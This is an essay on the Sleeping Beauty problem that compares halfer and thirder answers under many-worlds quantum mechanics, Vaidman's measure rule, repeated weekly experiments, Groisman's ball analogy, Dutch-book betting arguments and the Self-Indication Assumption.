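Zhang defends a credence of 1/2 in Heads for the one-coin experiment itself. Zhang grants that a second toss would add a world, but thinks it would not change Beauty's credence. On this view, the squared amplitude is the probability of a world, not of an event within it. The photon splits the world once, into a Heads world and a Tails world, each with probability 1/2, so Heads has probability 1/2. The factor 1/√2 in the state already makes the squares add up to 1, so adding the squared amplitudes for the three awakenings and dividing by their sum, 3/2, normalises the same quantities twice.

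The best reply is to accept the probabilities of the two worlds but deny that they determine Beauty's credence. The squares add up to 1 over all the worlds at any one time, but Beauty has to spread her credence over two days. Monday's squares add up to 1 and so do Tuesday's, for a total of 2. Leaving out the day she sleeps through reduces the total to 3/2. Dividing the weights by that total turns them into credences over a new list of possibilities. Sebens and Carroll say that their weights need not add up to 1, since one branch may contain several observers and another none.

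A halfer sometimes has to divide as well. Suppose the experimenters never wake Beauty after Heads. The Heads world still has a probability of 1/2, but if she wakes, she should be certain of Tails. She gets that certainty by dividing the probability of Tails, 1/2, by the total probability of the worlds in which she wakes, which is also 1/2. So someone who has just woken up can't always use squared amplitudes as her credences.

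A halfer can still defend Zhang's conclusion by accepting the division but disputing the weights in the sum. If the experimenters wake Beauty n times in a world of measure μ, Vaidman weights each awakening by μ, whereas the rival rule divides the measure equally and weights each by μ/n. With one coin, the rival rule gives Heads 1/2. It is attractive because Beauty's credence in Heads when she wakes equals the Born-rule probability however many awakenings follow Tails. In Bostrom's case of a million further days, she still answers 1/2.

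The difficulty, as for David Lewis, comes when she learns that it is Monday. If the experimenters have not yet sent the photon at the mirror, the Born rule gives Heads 1/2, but a Beauty who has shared out the measure and updates in the usual way gives it 2/3. In Bostrom's case she gives it

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2,000,002) = 1,000,001/1,000,002

so she is almost certain how a photon that nobody has yet sent will behave at a half-silvered mirror. Vaidman's rule gives 1/2 on Monday however many awakenings follow Tails.

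A halfer could reply, as Zhang does to Elga's argument, that a Beauty who knows the measurement is still to come has different information. Wilson points out that the halfer then has to answer 1/2 if the toss is on Sunday and 1/3 if it is on Monday night, although the schedule of awakenings is the same. The halfer's other option is to give up the usual rule for updating, as double halfers do.

### What the quantum formalism decides

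Both rules start from the same amplitudes, so the formalism does not determine which one to use. Ridley expresses the idea behind Vaidman's postulate as indifference between branches that occupy the same amount of reality. This idea does not settle the choice either, because it applies to different branches, not to two mornings in the same branch.

The formalism undermines Peter Lewis's claim that a believer in many worlds must be a halfer. A second quantum toss produces a different state, with three worlds instead of two, so someone who accepts many worlds can answer 1/3 with one coin and 1/2 with two. But showing that she must answer 1/3 with one coin requires a further premise. This could be Sebens and Carroll's principle that it does not matter when an awakening happens, or the claim that once she knows it is Monday, her credence in Heads should match the Born rule. The second option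 is Elga's step about Monday applied to a photon.

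## Does the quantum answer settle the puzzle for an ordinary coin?

The original puzzle concerns an ordinary coin, and many people who argue about it do not believe in many worlds. Vaidman argues that a quantum coin is the best fair coin anyone could make, so if Beauty's credence should be 1/3 when the experimenters use a photon, it should also be 1/3 when they use a penny.

### Does the step work without many worlds?

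Vaidman points out that Beauty's belief about the result is self-locating if a photon decides it and there are many worlds, but not if a penny decides it in a single world. David Lewis objected to revising an opinion about the world without new evidence about it. That objection therefore applies only to the penny, and Vaidman suggests that Lewis might accept 1/3 for the quantum coin. But then Lewis would have a reason to treat the two coins differently.

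Someone who believes in many worlds can fairly safely apply the quantum answer to an ordinary coin. If quantum events in the tosser's hand decide how the coin lands, it is a quantum coin too. If they don't, Beauty still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and faces the same schedule of awakenings, so it would be odd if her answer depended on the physics of the toss.

Someone who rejects many worlds can also agree that the photon and the penny deserve the same credence. But for her the photon, like the penny, has only one outcome in one world, so Lewis's objection applies to both. The calculation with measures assumed that the Heads world and the Tails world both exist, which she denies. To persuade her, Vaidman would need the stronger premise that Beauty's credence should be the same whether or not many worlds is true. This premise has some appeal, since nothing Beauty sees on waking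 could tell her which theory is right. But anyone who agrees with Lewis that it matters whether a belief is self-locating has a principled reason to reject it. Widstam (2020), in *Everettian Illusion of Probability and its Implications for Doomsday and Sleeping Beauty*, also rejects this premise, arguing that the correct analysis of the puzzle depends on whether many worlds is true.

The step also works in reverse, since someone who is sure of 1/2 for the penny can conclude that the answer for the photon must also be 1/2 and that Vaidman has weighted the awakenings wrongly. We therefore need a separate argument for the ordinary coin.

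### Two weeks of Sleeping Beauty

Vaidman has an argument for 1/3 that doesn't use quantum mechanics. Beauty sleeps for 100 years, and the experimenters run the usual experiment every week, with a new toss each Sunday. When she wakes, she does not know which week it is. In a simpler arrangement, they wake her 7,827 times and set a coin beside her, Heads up on 2,609 occasions and Tails up on 5,218, in random order. Here her credence in Heads should plainly be 1/3. One would expect the same numbers of Heads and Tails awakenings from 5,218 weekly tosses, and with so many tosses the proportion is very unlikely to be much different. Her credence in the 100-year experiment should therefore be very close to 1/3. Vaidman argues that because every coin is fair and every week is alike, not knowing the week can't matter, so a Beauty who sleeps for only one week should give the same answer.

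He then shortens the experiment to two weeks to show where the halfer goes wrong. The two tosses can come out in four ways:

| Results | Awakenings | Credence in Heads, given these results | Halfer's credence in these results | Credence weighted by awakenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Heads | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2/12 |
| Heads, Tails | 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/12 |
| Tails, Heads | 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/12 |
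| Tails, Tails | 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 4/12 |

A halfer who follows David Lewis gives each row 1/4, because waking tells her nothing about the tosses. Her credence that this week's coin landed Heads is then

1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/12

If she weights the rows by their awakenings instead, she gets

2/12 × 1 + 3/12 × 1/3 + 3/12 × 1/3 + 4/12 × 0 = 1/3

The thirder gives the same answer for one week and for two, but the halfer's answer falls from 1/2 to 5/12. The halfer's method gives 31/80 for three weeks, and the result approaches 1/3 as the number of weeks grows.

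Vaidman concludes that Lewis's approach is inconsistent unless Lewis denies that the one-week and two-week experiments must give the same answer. A halfer can deny this on grounds that Vaidman's own discussion suggests. The question in the one-week experiment is about "the coin", but in the two-week experiment it is about "this week's coin", which makes it a self-locating question. A halfer who thinks this difference matters can accept a different probability in each experiment.

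The denial leads to a difficulty, however. Suppose that in the two-week experiment the experimenters tell Beauty that it is the first week. The question is now only about the first coin, but if she divides her credence equally among the awakenings in each row and updates in the usual way, she still answers 5/12. She would have answered 1/2 if the experimenters had not planned to toss a separate coin the following week. She could avoid this by giving each week a credence of 1/2 and then applying the halfer's answer within the week. But if she then learned that the tosses came out Heads and then Tails, she would have to give the one Heads awakening as much credence as the two Tails awakenings together, although she can't tell any of the three apart. Vaidman's argument does not show that the halfer's position is contradictory, but it supports 1/3 for an ordinary coin better than the inference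 from the photon case does, because it requires no view about quantum mechanics.

Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, also argues for 1/3 without relying on many worlds, by adding an outsider, Prince Probability, who may or may not meet Beauty. A simple case shows why an outsider poses a problem for halfers. Suppose the prince visits on Monday or Tuesday, chosen at random. He has a 1/2 chance of finding her awake if the coin landed Heads and is certain to if it landed Tails. When he finds her awake, his credence in Heads should be (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3. A halfer Beauty who meets him stays at 1/2, because he was equally likely to come on either day. The two can talk for as long as they like and still disagree about the coin, though both began at 1/2. The halfer has to say that they differ because he might have found her asleep, whereas she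 could not have found herself asleep.

### Green and red balls

Groisman (2008) proposed in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare* that 1/2 and 1/3 answer different questions. A machine tosses a fair coin repeatedly. After Heads it puts one green ball in a box, and after Tails it puts in two red ones. On any given toss, the probability that it puts in a green ball is 1/2. Each toss adds an average of 1/2 a green ball and 3/2 balls in total, so after many tosses about (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3 of the balls are green, and the probability of drawing a green one is 1/3.

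Groisman thinks that "the coin landed Heads" is ambiguous in the same way. Beauty should answer 1/2 if it describes the toss, and 1/3 if it describes her awakening and so means "this is a Heads awakening". Since the experimenters question her when she wakes, Groisman thinks they are asking about the awakening, and he sides with the thirders. He denies that she has changed her mind since Sunday, because the two credences concern different events. But when Beauty is awake, she knows that the two statements are either both true or both false, which is the objection Wilson raised against Peter Lewis's later proposal.

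Zhang admires the example but thinks the experimenters' question is closer to the one about putting a ball in. Drawing from the box is a second experiment, in which 100 tosses give 150 possible draws because every Tails counts twice.

*Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2024) raises a different doubt, which is that the experimenters toss Beauty's coin only once. If the machine also stops after one toss, the box holds either one green ball or two red ones, and the probability of drawing a green ball is 1/2. After two tosses the probability is 5/12, and after three it is 31/80. These are the halfer's figures for one, two and three weeks. The box gives 1/3 only when it holds the balls from a great many tosses. It therefore supports 1/3 for a single experiment only if the number of repetitions makes no difference. Vaidman's argument takes this as a premise, and a halfer denies it.

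A quantum coin suits the box better because, if many worlds is true, a single toss produces one Heads awakening and two Tails awakenings, as if one green ball and two red ones were all in the box together. The method that Groisman and colleagues adopted in 2013 replaces the long run with measures. The Heads world has measure 1/2, which corresponds to putting a green ball in. The Heads awakening has (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3 of the total over all awakenings, which corresponds to drawing a green ball out. Groisman had reached the same number in 2008 but explained it differently, holding that ordinary probability theory was enough and that Beauty's location in time need not come into it, whereas the calculation with measures starts from her ignorance of where she is.

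### A bet at every awakening

Vaidman takes a person's credence in an event to be the value of an "intelligent bet" on it, and notes that this approach would not always work if David Lewis were right. A bet offered at every awakening pays out twice after Tails, which seems to favour thirders, but the right odds depend on Beauty's theory of choice as well as her credence.

Suppose the experimenters offer her a bet each time she wakes, which wins $60 if the coin landed Heads and loses $40 if it landed Tails. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* uses these stakes. After Tails, she faces the same choice on both days. Because nothing distinguishes the two awakenings, she can assume she will choose the same way each time. If she counts both choices, accepting the bet loses her $80 if the coin landed Tails.

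| | She counts only the present bet | She counts both bets |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in Heads 1/2 | 1/2 × 60 − 1/2 × 40 = +$10: accepts | 1/2 × 60 − 1/2 × 80 = −$10: refuses |
| Credence in Heads 1/3 | 1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 40 = −$6.67: refuses | 1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 80 = −$33.33: refuses |

A halfer who counts both bets accepts the same bets as a thirder who counts one, so an observer could not tell them apart from bets of this kind alone. Each would need a prize of at least $80 on Heads to risk $40 at each Tails awakening. With a $60 prize, both add 1/2 × 60 for the Heads awakening and subtract 1/2 × 40 for each of the two Tails awakenings, which makes −$10. The thirder then divides by 3/2 to get −$6.67.

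Under causal decision theory, Beauty counts only what her present choice brings about, while under evidential decision theory she can also treat that choice as a sign of what she does on the other day. The blog post argues that she should reason causally. Zhang reports that Frank Arntzenius separated Beauty's credence from the odds she should accept, and that Rachael Briggs developed the point with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money however the coin lands. In Christopher Hitchcock's Dutch book, Beauty takes a bet on Sunday that loses 15 on Heads and wins 15 on Tails. At each awakening she takes another that wins 10 on Heads and loses 10 on Tails. Ignoring the tiny bonuses that make her willing to bet, her total is −15 + 10 = −5 after Heads and 15 − 20 = −5 after Tails. A halfer who reasons causally accepts all of these bets, but one who reasons evidentially refuses the bets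 at the awakenings. Briggs constructed a similar Dutch book against thirders who reason evidentially.

Zhang recommends that Beauty be a halfer and reason evidentially, partly because on Monday her Tuesday choice still lies in the future, so she can't treat it as a settled fact. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, weakens the case for that combination with a variant of the puzzle in which evidential reasoners lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. Only thirders who reason causally avoid all of these losing bets. This favours 1/3, but it will do little to persuade anyone who blames the losses on a bad rule for choosing rather than a bad credence. *Bayesian Beauty* argues more broadly that if halfers should not bet at the odds that match their beliefs, one can't in general define a person's credence as the odds she would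 accept. Vaidman's definition of credence is thus in dispute, so he can't use it as a neutral test.

### Do more observers make a theory more likely?

When thirders wake in the experiment, they are more confident of Tails, the result that brings more awakenings. Similar reasoning about the universe favours theories on which it contains more observers. The general principle, called the Self-Indication Assumption, gives such theories extra credence in advance. Bostrom rejects this principle, but Peter Lewis and others defend similar ones, which they think cancel the Doomsday Argument. That argument favours smaller total human populations and so an earlier end to humanity.

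Bradley (2010), in *Confirmation in a Branching World*, uses this pattern against thirders. Suppose an observer gives a credence of 1/2 to many worlds and 1/2 to a single-world theory in which chance decides each quantum result. She makes a measurement with two equally likely results. There are now two observers according to many worlds and one according to the single-world theory, just as there are two awakenings after Tails and one after Heads. If she reasons like a thirder, she should raise her credence in many worlds to 2/3 before she looks at the result. Ten such measurements would make the odds 1,024 to 1, and according to many worlds, splitting happens all the time. Bradley remarks that, on this reasoning, the ancients could have had overwhelming evidence for many worlds just by thinking of the theory and observing the weather.

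Bradley blames a mistake about evidence, which also shows up in Technicolor Beauty, a variant by Michael Titelbaum. At each awakening the experimenters show Beauty a sheet of paper. After Tails she sees red on one day and blue on the other, and after Heads a further toss picks the colour of her only sheet. If she sees red, Bayes' theorem seems to lower her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 1/3, because red was certain to appear on some day after Tails but only half likely to appear after Heads. Blue would have the same effect, so this reasoning supports Tails whatever she sees. Bradley answers that Beauty has learned something more specific, namely that today's paper is red. If she is no more likely to find herself on a red day than on a blue one, this has probability 1/2 after either Heads or Tails, so her credence stays at 1/2. An observer who sees "up" has likewise learned that "up" occurred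 in this world, which has probability 1/2 on either theory.

Zhang defends 1/2 differently, accepting that seeing red paper lowers Beauty's credence in Heads to 1/3 but denying that this determines what she should have believed before she saw it. Zhang argues that red and blue are not exclusive, since Beauty sees both if the coin lands Tails. That is true of the whole experiment, but she sees only one sheet at each awakening. Bradley's answer serves halfers better, because Zhang's Beauty would have a credence of 1/2 with her eyes shut while knowing it would fall to 1/3 as soon as she opened them, whatever colour she saw.

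Wilson agrees with Bradley about the paper and the measurement but remains a thirder. He thinks a sensible thirder already has a credence of 1/3 before she sees any paper. On Sunday she knew that she had no inside information about a chance event. When she wakes, she can no longer be sure of this, because it may be Tuesday, and being awake on Tuesday would mean that the coin had landed Tails. The observer in the laboratory does not lose any similar assurance, because no chance process decided which theory of physics is true. A thirder can therefore answer 1/3 without getting easy evidence for many worlds.

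Bradley's *Reply to Wilson* (2014) disputes both halves of this. It defends David Lewis's view that "it is Monday" is evidence for Heads by comparing this news to an imperfect crystal ball, which shows a picture if a coin will land Heads and nothing if it will land Tails. Just as a blank ball is evidence for Tails, learning that it is not Tuesday is evidence for Heads. Thirders can agree, since the news raises their credence in Heads from 1/3 to 1/2. The comparison explains why Beauty's credence in Heads should rise when she learns that it is Monday, but it does not show that it should rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

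Bradley's examples about chance are a stronger objection. In one, the schedule of awakenings depends on whether the number of stars visible on Monday night is odd or even, and Beauty starts with a credence of 1/2 in each. Bradley thinks that if thirders are right about the coin, they should say the same about the stars, even if chance has nothing to do with the stars. In another, God tosses a fair coin to decide whether to create a single world or many. Wilson's account seems to imply that a measurement would then favour many worlds, but it is hard to see why God's method of choosing should matter to the inhabitants. Wilson had discussed a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem based on a mathematical theorem, and doubted that 1/3 was the right answer to it.

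The cases differ in measure of existence, and this difference does not depend on chance. If many worlds is true and the world has a measure of 1 before the quantum measurement, the measurement splits it into two worlds of measure 1/2 each. The two observers together then have the same measure as the one observer in the rival theory. A second awakening does not split the world, so it adds to the total if each awakening has the full measure of its world. Vaidman assumes that each does, but halfers need not.

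| | Weight with one observer or awakening | Weight with two | Credence in the first hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or Tails | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 |
| Single world or many worlds | 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |

The first row stays the same if we replace the coin with stars, and the second stays the same if God tosses a coin to decide which theory is true. A thirder who weights by measure can therefore agree with Bradley that chance is irrelevant and still deny that every measurement supports many worlds.

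This use of the measure goes further than Vaidman's rule, which compares worlds within one quantum state. The second row compares a universe that splits with one that does not. Quantum mechanics does not fix the relative weights of the two universes. Setting both totals to 1 is natural, because "up" then has a weight of 1/2 under either theory, but it is an extra assumption.

Weighting by measure also doesn't stop thirders from favouring crowded worlds. If one theory puts a million times as many observers in a single world as another does, their weights add up just as those of extra awakenings do. *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* mentions that cosmologists have taken up the puzzle because they face a similar problem, with many possible spacetimes and many observers in each. If every observer has the full weight of the spacetime they live in, more populous spacetimes get more credence.
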